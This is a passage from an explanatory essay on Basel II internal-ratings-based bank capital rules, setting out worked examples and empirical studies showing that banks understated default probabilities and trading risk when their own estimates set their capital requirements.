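The risky company is 20 times as likely to default as the safe one, but the bank needs only about four times as much capital for its loan. The risk weight rises fastest at the lowest PDs and more slowly as PD increases. According to the same annex, raising PD from 0.05 to 0.10 per cent adds 10 points to the risk weight, while raising it from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, a change ten times as large, adds only 7.3.

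Most of this comes from converting the default rate in an average year into the rate in a very bad one. A very safe company hardly ever defaults except when the whole economy is in trouble, so its chance of default is 34 times higher in the bad year than on average. For the risky company the multiple is between 9 and 10. The multiple has to shrink as PD rises, since no default rate can exceed 100 per cent. Correlation also falls as PD rises, which lowers the multiple further. If R had stayed at 23.4 per cent for the risky company, its default rate in the bad year would have been 26 per cent instead of 19. The maturity factor also raises capital by a larger proportion for safe borrowers, because their credit quality has more room to deteriorate.

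The Committee set the bad year at one in a thousand partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. That margin helps against honest mistakes, but it does not reduce the incentive to understate risk, because a bank that reports a lower PD still needs less capital.

The Committee also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan. More advanced models adjust for the rest of the bank's portfolio, but the Committee judged this too complex for most banks and supervisors. The formula therefore requires the same capital for €50 million lent to one company as for €50 million spread over a thousand companies with the same PD, although the single loan is riskier. Supervisors have to deal with such concentrations separately.

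### One portfolio under both accords

For the bank with €50 million of loans at a PD of 0.1 per cent and €50 million at 2 per cent, Basel I requires €8 million of capital. It would require the same if all the loans were safe or all were risky. IRB requires €5.78 million for this mix, but would require €2.37 million if all the loans were safe and €9.19 million if all were risky.

If the bank reports every probability of default a quarter too low, 0.1 per cent becomes 0.075 per cent and 2 per cent becomes 1.5 per cent. The risk weights then fall to 25.0 and 105.6 per cent.

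| Capital required (€ million, rounded) | Basel I | IRB, accurate PDs | IRB, PDs a quarter too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million of safe loans | 4.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| €50 million of risky loans | 4.00 | 4.59 | 4.22 |
| Total | 8.00 | 5.78 | 5.23 |

The bank saves about €0.56 million of capital, or nearly 10 per cent of its requirement, without changing its loans. It could use that capital to make another €10.6 million of loans in the same mix. Under Basel I, a bank had to sell loans or lend to riskier borrowers to save capital, but under Basel II it needs only a lower PD estimate that its supervisor will accept. Behn and colleagues found that German banks reported PDs below the default rates that followed.

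The safe loans save less in euros than the risky ones, but their requirement falls by a larger share, 16 per cent against 8, even though their PD is misstated by only 0.025 percentage points. If the safe half consists of 1,000 equal loans, a supervisor would expect ten defaults in a decade at the true PD of 0.1 per cent and 7.5 at the reported PD of 0.075 per cent. Seeing ten defaults would not prove that the PD was understated. Even if 0.075 per cent were correct and companies defaulted independently, ten or more defaults would occur in about 22 per cent of decades. On 1,000 risky loans, the supervisor would expect 200 defaults in a decade at the true PD and 150 at the reported one. Chance is a much less likely explanation for that gap, although a long recession could still explain some of it. The risk weight is therefore most sensitive to PD for safe loans, where defaults provide the least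 evidence of whether the PD is right.

Banks on the advanced version can save more capital by understating LGD than by understating PD. The formula multiplies everything by LGD, so cutting it by a quarter cuts the requirement by a quarter, from €5.78 million to €4.34 million. If the bank understated both PD and LGD by a quarter, it would need €3.92 million, about a third less than it should. Evidence on LGD accumulates slowly, because a bank learns what it can recover only from borrowers that have defaulted. Comparing banks' estimates is also less useful for checking LGD than for checking PD. Two banks lending to the same company ought to agree on its PD, but Hinterschweiger and colleagues point out that their recoveries depend on how well each pursues its debts, so they can honestly report different LGDs.

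Supervisors also want an LGD for downturns, when collateral sells for less. The Basel Committee considered writing a formula to convert banks' average LGDs into downturn LGDs, as it had done for PD. It decided that banks' methods were still developing too fast for a single formula and left banks using the advanced approach to make the adjustment themselves.

Later reforms put a leverage ratio and an output floor, which is a lower limit on model-based requirements, beneath the formula.

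### The case for risk-sensitive capital

Basel II's designers had good reasons to want capital to follow risk. Behn and colleagues note that requiring more capital for riskier loans should be an unambiguous improvement if regulators can observe risk and enforce their rules perfectly. Suppose the bank in the example moves €10 million from safe companies to risky ones. Its requirement stays the same under Basel I, but under IRB with accurate PDs it needs another €0.68 million of capital, so it will switch only if the extra interest justifies holding that capital.

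If the bank understates every PD by a quarter, the same switch raises its required capital by €0.64 million. The bank then has too little capital overall, but it keeps most of its incentive to prefer safe borrowers. The incentive would weaken much more if the bank understated only the PDs of its risky borrowers. If it reported 1 per cent for the risky companies, for instance, the switch would raise its required capital by only €0.50 million.

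A measure that ignores risk can also make very different banks look alike. Hinterschweiger and colleagues compare British and German banks in 1930, which had similar ratios of capital to total assets. The British banks mostly dealt in the money market and made short-term loans to companies, while the German banks provided long-term finance to industry. When liquid assets are given a weight of zero, the British banks were almost a quarter better capitalised. Germany had a banking crisis in 1931, and Britain had none that decade. Two countries prove little, but German legislators concluded that capital measures should account for risk, and in 1934 they gave government debt a weight of zero and other loans a weight of 100 per cent.

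In the early 1980s, US regulators required a minimum ratio of capital to total assets with no risk weights, and banks' holdings of safe, liquid assets declined. Hinterschweiger and colleagues summarise a 1988 study by Furlong of 98 bank holding companies. Those constrained by the ratio cut their low-risk liquid assets more than the others did, as one would expect if they were making room for riskier assets. But the overall risk of the two groups, judged by the volatility of their share prices, rose by about the same amount. The constrained banks may have changed which assets they held without becoming riskier than their peers, or the measure may have been too noisy to show a difference.

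Concern about those liquid assets was one reason US regulators began negotiating with the Bank of England in 1986 over a common system of risk weights. The talks led to Basel I. The Basel Committee likewise said it preferred weights to a simple ratio because they do not deter banks from holding low-risk assets. It also thought that weights made it fairer to compare banking systems and easier to include promises and guarantees that do not appear on the balance sheet. Basel II applied the same logic within the asset classes that Basel I had given a single weight.

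More detailed rules also give firms more distinctions to dispute. Hinterschweiger and colleagues illustrate this with a British tax that exempted some foods but not potato crisps. The maker of Pringles argued in court that they were not crisps, and won in 2008 before a higher court reversed the decision. A flat tax on all food would have avoided this dispute. The 1988 accord was about 10,000 words long, while the European Union's version of the later rules has more than 250,000. The three economists conclude that Basel II closed some of the old loopholes but did not end arbitrage.

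### UK mortgages after Basel II

Hinterschweiger and colleagues also tested whether Basel II reduced risk shifting. Under Basel I, UK banks needed the same capital for a mortgage whether the borrower had put down a large deposit or almost none. Under Basel II, the requirement for IRB banks rose with the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's price. Banks on the standardised approach still had a flat risk weight up to a ratio of 80 per cent, and above that their weights mostly rose less steeply than under IRB. If capital requirements influence lending, IRB banks should have moved towards borrowers with larger deposits.

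The data covered individual UK mortgages from April 2005 to December 2013, excluding buy-to-let mortgages. There were too few banking groups to compare directly, so the study compared postcode areas quarter by quarter. It tested whether safer mortgages made up a larger share of lending where and when IRB banks were more active. The regressions controlled for permanent differences between postcodes, nationwide quarterly changes, and factors such as interest rates, borrowers' incomes and the size of the banks.

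| Loan-to-value ratio | Coefficient on IRB banks' share of lending |
|---|---|
| 70–75% | +3.5 |
| 75–80% | +3.5 |
| 80–85% | +2.0 |
| 85–90% | −2.8 |
| 90–95% | −3.8 |
| 95–100% | −3.7 |

All six results are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. They have no stated units but make sense as percentage points. On that reading, if a postcode went from no IRB lending to only IRB lending, the share of its mortgages at 90–95 per cent of the home's price would fall by 3.8 points. The fall is moderate, and its direction is consistent with the case for risk-sensitive capital.

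The result is less certain because the financial crisis fell in the middle of the period and IRB banks tended to be large. If large banks retreated from risky mortgages after the crisis for reasons unrelated to capital rules, the estimated effect of IRB could include that retreat. The economists acknowledge that an omitted factor like this could affect the result and say only that Basel II "may have" reduced risk shifting. The causation could also run the other way. If IRB banks specialised in borrowers with large deposits, they would win more business in any postcode where such borrowers happened to become more common, and the regressions control only for differences between postcodes that stay the same over time.

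A separate 2017 study by Benetton and colleagues, which the three economists cite, also found evidence of this specialisation. IRB gave large UK banks a cost advantage in low-risk mortgages and helped them take market share from smaller lenders, while more of the high-risk mortgages ended up at small banks outside IRB. Some of the risk may therefore have moved to other banks instead of leaving the financial system.

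The UK evidence still gives some reason to think that lending responds to risk-sensitive charges, but it is weaker support for letting banks produce the risk estimates. A regulator could set a weight for each loan-to-value band in its own table, and an examiner can read the loan size and home valuation from the mortgage file. Such a table would give banks much of the same reason to prefer borrowers with larger deposits, without relying on the banks' estimates of default.

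## What banks reported once their own models set their capital

A low probability of default (PD) can mean that a borrower is safe or that its bank has understated the risk, and nobody can tell which from the PD alone. To test whether capital rules influence the PDs banks report, a researcher needs two estimates of the same borrower's risk in the same year, one that determines a bank's capital and one that does not. The gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany produced thousands of such pairs.

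### One company, two estimates

Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that chose the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach made about half of the loans. These banks moved their portfolios to IRB one at a time, usually over about five years, so a bank could have some company loans under IRB and others still under the standardised approach, where the probability of default (PD) did not affect capital. The banks reported PDs for both groups of loans because they needed a record of estimates to get their remaining models approved.

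Suppose a company borrows from two of these banks, and only the first has moved the relevant portfolio to IRB. Loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of the borrower's loans, so both banks are estimating the chance of the same event. But only the first bank can lower its capital requirement by reporting a lower PD.

For 2008 to 2012, the Bundesbank's register of large loans contained about 50,800 annual records of loans to companies that had some loans where the estimated probability of default (PD) determined the bank's capital and others where it did not. For the same company in the same year, the PD was on average 29 per cent lower where it determined capital. The gap was still 22 per cent after Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks in each year, which may include some banks being more optimistic than others.

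The median probability of default in the data was 0.38 per cent. If that is 22 to 29 per cent too low, the correct figure is between 0.49 and 0.54 per cent, and an unsecured loan of €100 needs €5.85 to €6.09 of capital instead of €5.19. Behn and colleagues describe the capital requirements as 12.5 to 17.5 per cent lower, though strictly that is how much the requirements would have to rise to reach the correct level.

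There is no sign in the losses that the IRB loans were safer for some other reason, such as better collateral, which might still have justified a lower requirement. Banks' initial write-offs were similar for the two groups or slightly higher under IRB, and final losses on whole IRB portfolios were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher.

Banks also charged the same company one to two percentage points more interest on IRB loans, which suggests to Behn and colleagues that the banks knew about the extra risk. The register does not record interest rates, so the three economists had to infer them from repayment schedules and companies' accounts, and could do so for only 1,677 of the paired records.

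### Estimates and actual defaults

The pairs show that banks reported lower PDs when capital depended on them. To find out which PDs were more accurate, Behn and colleagues compared the average PD in each group with the share of loans that defaulted over the next four quarters. The table covers all company loans by the 45 banks, with figures in per cent.

| | IRB: average PD | IRB: defaults | Standardised: average PD | Standardised: defaults |
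|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53 | 3.05 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| 2009 | 1.93 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.48 |
| 2010 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 1.73 |
| 2011 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 1.88 |
| 2012 | 1.60 | 2.13 | 2.37 | 1.93 |

Banks underestimated defaults every year on internal ratings-based (IRB) loans, where the estimated probability of default (PD) affected capital. On loans where the PD had no effect on capital, they predicted defaults almost exactly in 2008 and overestimated them afterwards. The IRB loans had lower PDs than the other loans but defaulted more often.

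To estimate the missing capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the 237,985 IRB loan records into four equal groups by reported probability of default. They applied the IRB formula to the unsecured part of the loans twice, first using each group's average reported probability of default and then using its actual default rate.

| Reported PD | Unsecured lending (€ billion) | Capital per €100, reported PDs | Capital per €100, actual defaults | Shortfall (€ billion) |
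|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | 580 | €1.90 | €6.10 | 24.4 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 147 | €3.90 | €7.80 | 5.7 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 121 | €6.70 | €9.40 | 3.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 156 | €13.50 | €14.30 | 1.2 |

The total requirement rises by 76 per cent, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. About 70 per cent of the €34.7 billion shortfall comes from the loans that banks reported as safest. The average estimated probability of default in that group was 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted.

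Sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates this pattern somewhat. If every bank estimated risk honestly but with random errors, the group with the lowest PDs would contain many companies whose risk the banks had underestimated by chance, so its defaults would exceed predictions. The group with the highest PDs would contain many companies whose risk the banks had overestimated, so its defaults would fall short of predictions, but they were actually 1.2 times the predicted rate. Random error can therefore explain part of the difference between the groups, but not why defaults exceeded predictions in all four.

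The €34.7 billion figure is rough for two other reasons. It applies each group's average default rate to all of the group's lending, so it would be too high if large loans defaulted less often than small ones. It also comes from five years that included a severe recession.

### Where a lower PD saves the most

If banks report low PDs to save capital, they should do it most for low-risk companies, because a given drop in PD reduces capital most under the IRB formula when the PD is already low. Behn and colleagues therefore split the paired records by how risky the company was. PD estimates under IRB were about 30 per cent lower than those under the standardised approach for companies with below-median PDs, and about 12 per cent lower for companies above the median.

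Banks that are short of capital also have more to gain from reporting low risk. When banks had IRB loans to the same company in the same year, a bank with a capital ratio one percentage point higher reported a PD about 2 per cent higher. Banks with ratios below 9.9 per cent underestimated defaults by a wide margin, while banks with ratios above 16.7 per cent overestimated them. Banks that earned more of their income from sources other than interest, and so depended less on their loans, also reported higher PDs.

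Larger banks reported higher PDs too. Behn and colleagues had no firm prediction about size, because a large bank can spend more on reducing its risk weights but also has other ways to save capital.

The evidence on the advanced version of IRB is weaker. Banks using it have more discretion, and their risk weights were lower on average than those of banks using the foundation version, while their loan losses were higher. But PDs were further below actual defaults for advanced loans than for foundation loans only in 2008, and from 2010 to 2012 the gap was larger for foundation loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks on the advanced version preferred to understate LGD, which is harder to check. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The differences were also mostly not statistically significant once they compared loans to the same company.

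### US banks that shared a loan

American regulators can compare banks' estimates in another way, because several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used confidential reports on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Fifteen banks reported probabilities of default (PDs), and Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PD with the median for the same loan.

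Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33 per cent. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they looked at changes within each bank over time, so it was not just a result of some banks always being less cautious and therefore both holding less capital and estimating lower risk. The pattern was stronger for large loans and for companies without publicly traded shares, where a bank has more room for judgement.

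Plosser and Santos also tested how well PDs explained loan interest rates, using only the banks that had arranged the loans and so had the most influence over the rates. The PDs from low-capital banks explained less of the variation in rates, as one would expect if those banks set prices using information that they left out of their PDs. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same two findings.

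Their data have some limitations that the German data do not. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median is a rough benchmark, and it does not show whether the high or the low estimate was right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period in which their PDs did not yet affect their capital, though they may have been preparing for the new rules.

The two studies also disagree about which loans' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest gap for loans to safe companies, while Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks understated risk more for loans to risky ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the IRB formula. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital, and Plosser and Santos reason that a high PD needs a larger cut to save a given amount. Each argument is reasonable, but if the same incentive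 can explain either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence for it. The finding that banks with little capital understate risk more is more convincing, because both studies predicted and found it.

Other work on US syndicated loans suggests that much of the disagreement between banks does not come from efforts to save capital. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large banks' probabilities of default (PDs) differed widely, but that only a few of the banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the dispersion to differences between credit models, and also point to banks' incentives and private information. If one bank's PD is well below another's, a supervisor therefore has reason to ask questions, but the gap does not prove under-reporting.

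### Losses on the trading desk

Showing that a bank's estimated probability of default (PD) was too low can take years of defaults, but its forecast of trading losses can be checked against actual losses the next day. Banks set capital for trading partly by value-at-risk (VaR). At the usual 99 per cent level, VaR is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large US, European and Canadian banks lost more than their own VaR.

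The data cover 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate bank's losses should exceed its VaR 0.63 times per quarter on average. The actual average was close, at 0.54, but the rate varied widely over time. Losses exceeded VaR only 0.09 times per quarter from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 times from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 times from 2010 to 2013. In the calmer years, banks reported more trading risk than they turned out to face.

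When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its VaR 1.17 more times in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average. This estimate allows for each bank's usual accuracy and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. The effect was stronger when trading was a larger part of the bank's business. It was also stronger when the bank's shares had recently done badly and when the financial system was under stress, both of which make raising capital especially hard.

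Bad models could produce the same pattern without any intention to save capital, because banks that were poorly prepared for the crisis would have both lost capital and kept exceeding their VaR. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank that exceeds its VaR up to four times in a year is in a "green" zone. A fifth time moves it into a "yellow" zone, with more scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks just below the threshold therefore have a strong reason to avoid exceeding their VaR again, while banks just above it already face much of the penalty.

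Banks just above the threshold exceeded their VaR almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five recent breaches probably has a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but that would hardly explain a fivefold difference. Breaches also cluster when markets are turbulent, so banks that have just crossed the threshold may be in the middle of a bad period. The main relationship between equity and breaches held when Begley and colleagues controlled for a bank's earlier breaches.

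Banks can lower their VaR through modelling choices that the rules allow. A bank should normally report a higher VaR after markets have been volatile, but Begley and colleagues found that this link was weaker at banks with less equity. More recently, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks calculate VaR, including the simulation method and how much past data they use. These choices systematically affected reported risk, and banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. In a solo study with a larger sample than Begley and colleagues had, Sizova also found that banks under-reported trading risk.

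### Was it the recession?

A recession can make an honest estimate look too low. German output fell until early 2009, so a bank that estimated PDs from the preceding good years would have underestimated defaults. This could explain some of the gap in 2008, when 3.05 per cent of IRB loans defaulted against a predicted 1.53 per cent.

It does not explain why the same banks predicted defaults so well for the loans not yet under IRB, or why their IRB estimates were still too low in 2012. Banks that estimate PDs from past data should overestimate defaults in a recovery, as these banks did for the standardised loans. Comparing two PDs for the same company in the same year also removes any effect of the economy common to both.

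IRB loans defaulted more often than the others in every year of the sample, including the recovery. This is evidence against another explanation for higher interest rates on IRB loans, which is that these loans were more exposed to the economy and defaulted together in bad years and hardly at all in good ones. Banks could have charged more for that exposure even if the average PD was right.

### Honest errors and the winner's curse

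Behn and colleagues found that the IRB models were somewhat better than the others at distinguishing companies that later defaulted from those that did not. They argue that any honest error should therefore have been smaller under IRB. This is only partly convincing, because a model can rank companies correctly and still underestimate their PDs. If a bank cut every PD by a quarter, the ranking would stay the same.

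Behn and colleagues ran a better test by comparing IRB loans made in the 12 months before Basel II took effect in 2007 with those made in the 12 months after. By 2009, PDs understated actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for the later loans than for the earlier ones, and by 2010 the difference was about one point. Standardised loans showed no significant difference between the two periods, so a general decline in lending standards before the crisis is unlikely to explain the gap.

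Banks did not, however, lower their PDs for existing customers when a portfolio moved to IRB. A supervisor would easily have noticed a sudden fall across a whole portfolio. A new loan has less of a record to compare its PD with, and some of the inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of judgement. If a loan officer has doubts about the managers but leaves them out of the rating, the approved model will produce a PD that is too low, even though the model itself has not changed.

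Honest banks could also end up with low PDs on their new loans. Suppose five banks estimate a company's PD at between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, and the truth is 1 per cent. Under IRB, the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and is likely to win the business. Only the winner's estimate appears in the credit register, so the recorded PDs are too low on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is consistent with the problem being concentrated in new loans, and it could also explain why standardised loans did not have it, since a low PD gives a bank no capital advantage there.

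Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened in some cases. Their main reply is that banks charged more for IRB loans, whereas a bank that won a customer through optimism should have charged less than its competitors.

That reply carries limited weight because it relies on inferred interest rates for a small share of the loans. This evidence makes it much more certain that the PDs were too low than that banks knew they were.

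Another possibility is that supervisors made the system too rigid. They required banks to keep to the approved models and could object if loan officers overrode the results too often, so PDs may have been slow to reflect bad news while interest rates adjusted freely. But slow estimates should also be slow to reflect good news, and so be too high once the economy recovers. If rigidity were the problem, giving banks more discretion should also have helped, but the average results for the advanced version weakly suggest the opposite.

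### Which portfolios moved first

Banks had some say over which portfolios they moved to IRB first, and this could distort the comparison. If a bank began with its safest customers, for example, its IRB loans would have low PDs because those customers were less likely to default. Comparing two PDs for the same company avoids this problem. The high default rate on IRB loans is also hard to reconcile with the idea that banks moved their safest customers first.

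Two facts count against the alternative explanation that banks began with the portfolios where their models happened to be too optimistic. Supervisors made this difficult by requiring at least three years of internal use and holding back models that performed badly. Such a choice would also have affected old and new loans alike, but the underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform.

Behn and colleagues take a subtler version more seriously. Supervisors usually compared a portfolio's average PD with its average default rate. A model whose PDs are too low for safe companies and too high for risky ones can pass that test and still reduce required capital, because required capital rises fastest with PD for safe companies. Banks may have favoured such models, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because IRB PDs were also too low on average. The order of adoption also cannot explain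 why banks with less capital reported lower PDs, since all the loans in that comparison were already under IRB.

### What supervisors could see

German supervisors had approved the models but did not notice the under-reporting. They had less information than Behn and colleagues, who could pool nearly 240,000 loan records over five years. Supervisors assessed hundreds of models one at a time, each with far fewer defaults to learn from, and did not observe interest rates. The under-reporting was less pronounced for companies with a rating from an outside agency, which gave supervisors something to compare the PD with, but only 0.1 per cent of the companies had one.

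International evidence also suggests that supervision matters. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank received approval to use IRB, its ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5 per cent. This was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 per cent without any new capital.

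Better measurement or a move into safer loans could explain the fall, but it was larger in countries where supervisors had many IRB banks to oversee, and smaller where the law on external audits was stronger, for instance where auditors had to report misconduct. Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that honest modelling mistakes should not depend on supervision, because a supervisor is unlikely to understand a bank's risks better than the bank does. Their argument goes a little too far, since an auditor can find a mistake in a model without knowing more about the borrowers than the bank does. Closer supervision could therefore reduce honest errors as well as deliberate ones.

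They found that before banks failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose at those that had not yet adopted IRB, as it should have. It did not rise at those that had adopted IRB, and it fell at the adopters that were weakly capitalised.

Other results in the study give less support to the idea of manipulation. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loans each bank made, the fall in risk weights was no longer statistically significant, although only 148 observations had the necessary data. Risk weights fell no more at banks approved for the advanced version than at the others. In some tests, most banks counted as "weakly capitalised" because the label included every bank up to one standard deviation above the average, but the main result held with a stricter definition.

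Supervisors may also see a problem and tolerate it. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 exercise in which European regulators told banks to strengthen their capital. Banks inflated their reported capital by reducing the deductions they had to make from it, with no matching increase in book equity. The extent of this inflation varied by country, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks. The study covers reported capital, not risk estimates, but the same leniency could extend to models. Behn and colleagues say their German results could mean either that supervisors were fooled or that they had become too close to the banks, and they offer no evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

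### More lending, and an open question about welfare

Banks that adopted IRB increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks between the two years before the reform and the two years after. Within the IRB banks, loans in portfolios that had already moved to IRB grew about 8 per cent more than loans in portfolios that had not. The reform therefore helped the largest banks, which were the ones using IRB, gain market share from smaller ones. It was meant to make the financial system safer, but the failure of a large bank does the most damage.

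The higher interest on IRB loans might have made up for some of the missing capital if banks had kept the income as a buffer. But over the sample period, IRB banks paid out 40 per cent of their profits to shareholders, while the other banks as a group retained all their earnings and raised new capital.

Behn and colleagues say that banks "optimized" the rules, which could mean choosing favourable inputs or failing to record bad news, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud. They do not conclude that the reform made society worse off. Companies may have benefited from the additional credit, and capital may have followed risk more closely across loans even though there was too little of it overall.

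Their figures allow a rough comparison with a flat 8 per cent rule, which would have required about €80 billion of capital for the €1,003 billion of unsecured IRB lending. This is almost exactly what the formula requires with actual default rates. In three of the four risk groups, the flat rule would also have come closer to the formula's result with actual default rates than the banks' reported PDs did. For the safest loans, it would have required €8 per €100 of lending, compared with €6.10 using actual default rates in the formula and €1.90 using the banks' own estimates.

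The exception is the riskiest group, where the banks' estimates gave €13.50, close to the €14.30 that actual defaults implied. A flat rule would have required only €8. The comparison also assumes that banks would have made the same loans under either rule, although a flat rule encourages banks to shift toward riskier loans.

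## Whether simple measures do better when reports are honest

One argument for simple rules applies even if every bank reports honestly. A bank's model estimates each probability of default (PD) from a limited record of past loans, so the estimate reflects chance events in that record as well as the borrower's risk. The resulting risk weights can be badly wrong. A flat rule does not use the record, so those chance events cannot affect it.

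### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the estimates scatter from one sample of data to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose a bank lends to two groups of companies. In the long run, 0.8 per cent of the safer group and 1.2 per cent of the riskier group default each year. A flat rule assigns both groups a default rate of 1 per cent. This is off by 0.2 percentage points for each group, so the rule's squared bias is 0.04, but its variance is zero because the 1 per cent never changes.

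The bank instead counts the defaults among its past loans to each group. This method has no bias, but with 1,000 past loans per group the bank expects only 8 defaults in one and 12 in the other. In roughly one sample in six, the safer group will have more defaults than the riskier one. The variance of the bank's estimates averages about 0.10, so the flat rule has less than half the error of the bank's method, even though it is wrong about both groups. With 10,000 loans per group, the variance falls to 0.01 and the bank's method is clearly better. The two methods have equal error at about 2,500 loans per group.

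Those figures assume that companies default independently. Suppose instead that each year has a one-in-five chance of being bad, and that both groups default at three times their long-run rate in bad years and at half their long-run rate in other years. Extra loans then help much less, because the bank needs more years of data. A five-year average has a variance of at least 0.2 however many loans the bank has, and the bank would need about 26 years of data to do as well as the flat rule. About a third of five-year records contain no bad year, and an honest bank with such a record reports PDs that are half what they should be.

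The flat rule does well here partly because the regulator chose a good number. At 1.5 per cent, it would do worse than the five-year estimates, with an average squared error of 0.29, though it would require too much capital rather than too little. The bank's data are more useful for ranking the groups than for setting the level. A recession raises defaults in both groups, so a bank with enough loans can tell which is riskier even if its data include no recession.

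*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), a revision of a 2014 Bank of England paper, compares curves fitted to 30 noisy observations of London's daily temperature. A cubic curve, which has at most two bends, predicted the whole year's temperatures best, although curves with more bends passed closer to the 30 points. Even a quadratic, which was too simple, predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10. The paper also cites research on investors who choose among 25 assets. Dividing the money equally did better than weighting the assets by their past returns and risks, unless the investor had more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data.

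### Simulated capital rules

Aikman and colleagues simulated three capital rules to see whether estimation error matters for bank capital. They started with Moody's annual default rates from 1920 to 2011 for corporate bonds of each credit rating. They joined randomly drawn ten-year stretches of these data into 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. The simulated bank held a mix of company loans similar to that of four large UK banks in 2012.

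Basel I and the standardised approach of Basel II gave the bank fixed risk weights. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank set the probability of default (PD) for each rating to the average default rate of the previous five years and reported it honestly. The table gives the percentage of years in which losses exceeded the bank's capital, which the IRB formula is designed to hold to 0.1 per cent.

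| Loans | IRB, five years of data | Basel I | Standardised approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated AA | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rated BB | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rated B | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rated CCC to C | 6.4 | 30 | 18.7 |
| Whole portfolio | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the whole portfolio, the honest IRB bank ran short of capital ten times as often as the formula is designed to allow. Its capital requirement was high just after a wave of defaults and fell once the years with those defaults dropped out of the five-year average, so the bank had the least capital at the end of a long calm period.

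The simple rules also required more capital, which would make any rule look safer. On average the IRB bank needed only two-thirds as much as the others. But the extra capital does not fully explain why the simple rules did better. For B-rated loans, the bank had about as much spare capital on average under IRB as under the standardised approach, yet losses exceeded it in 1.9 per cent of years under IRB and never under the standardised approach. Aikman and colleagues also rescaled the standardised weights to require the same average capital as IRB for each rating, and the fixed weights still did better. That test slightly favours the fixed weights, since a real regulator would not know the long-run average in advance.

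The results depend on how defaults are distributed over time. In a further simulation, Aikman and colleagues gave the distribution fatter tails, making extreme years more common, while keeping its mean and variance constant. The model-based rule tended to perform worse as the tails grew fatter.

The IRB bank met the 0.1 per cent target when it had about 20 years of default data instead of five. Basel II set five years as a minimum and told banks to use longer records if they had relevant ones, so the five-year simulation shows IRB close to its weakest. But a long record can mislead if the economy has changed, and the bank may be slow to notice that its borrowers have become riskier.

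Combining a model with a simple limit gave the best results for loans rated AA to B. Aikman and colleagues set a floor for each probability of default at half its historical average. With this floor, losses on these loans never exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardised approach. The floor restores some of the long-run information that a five-year average leaves out.

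The simulations leave out how banks respond to the rules, which matters most for the riskiest loans. For loans rated CCC to C, fixed weights were much too low, and losses exceeded capital in 30 per cent of years under Basel I. This shortfall hardly affected the simulated portfolio, because loans rated AA to B made up roughly 98 per cent of large UK banks' company lending. But a real bank under a flat rule would have a reason to make more of the riskiest loans.

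### Choosing the assets that look safest

Estimation error does more damage when a bank uses the estimates to choose its assets. Suppose a bank can lend to companies in 100 industries, all with a true PD of 1 per cent, and has records of 1,000 past loans in each. The average industry would have ten defaults, but by chance about one in 100 would have three or fewer. The bank would honestly estimate that industry's PD at 0.3 per cent or less. At 0.3 per cent, the IRB formula requires €4.35 of capital per €100 lent, instead of €7.39 at the true PD, with the same loss rate and maturity as in the earlier examples.

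If the bank then expands in the industry with the lowest requirement, it expands where its error is largest. The estimates could be right on average across all 100 industries and still be far too low for the loans the bank chooses to make. This is the winner's curse again, but with one bank choosing among its own estimates instead of several banks competing for one borrower.

Maymin and Maymin (2012), in *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk*, derive a version of this effect for traded securities, where banks' capital requirements depend on how much prices have moved. If 1,000 securities are equally volatile and a bank has 60 months of returns for each, the ten with the lowest measured volatility will show, on average, only 76 per cent of their true volatility.

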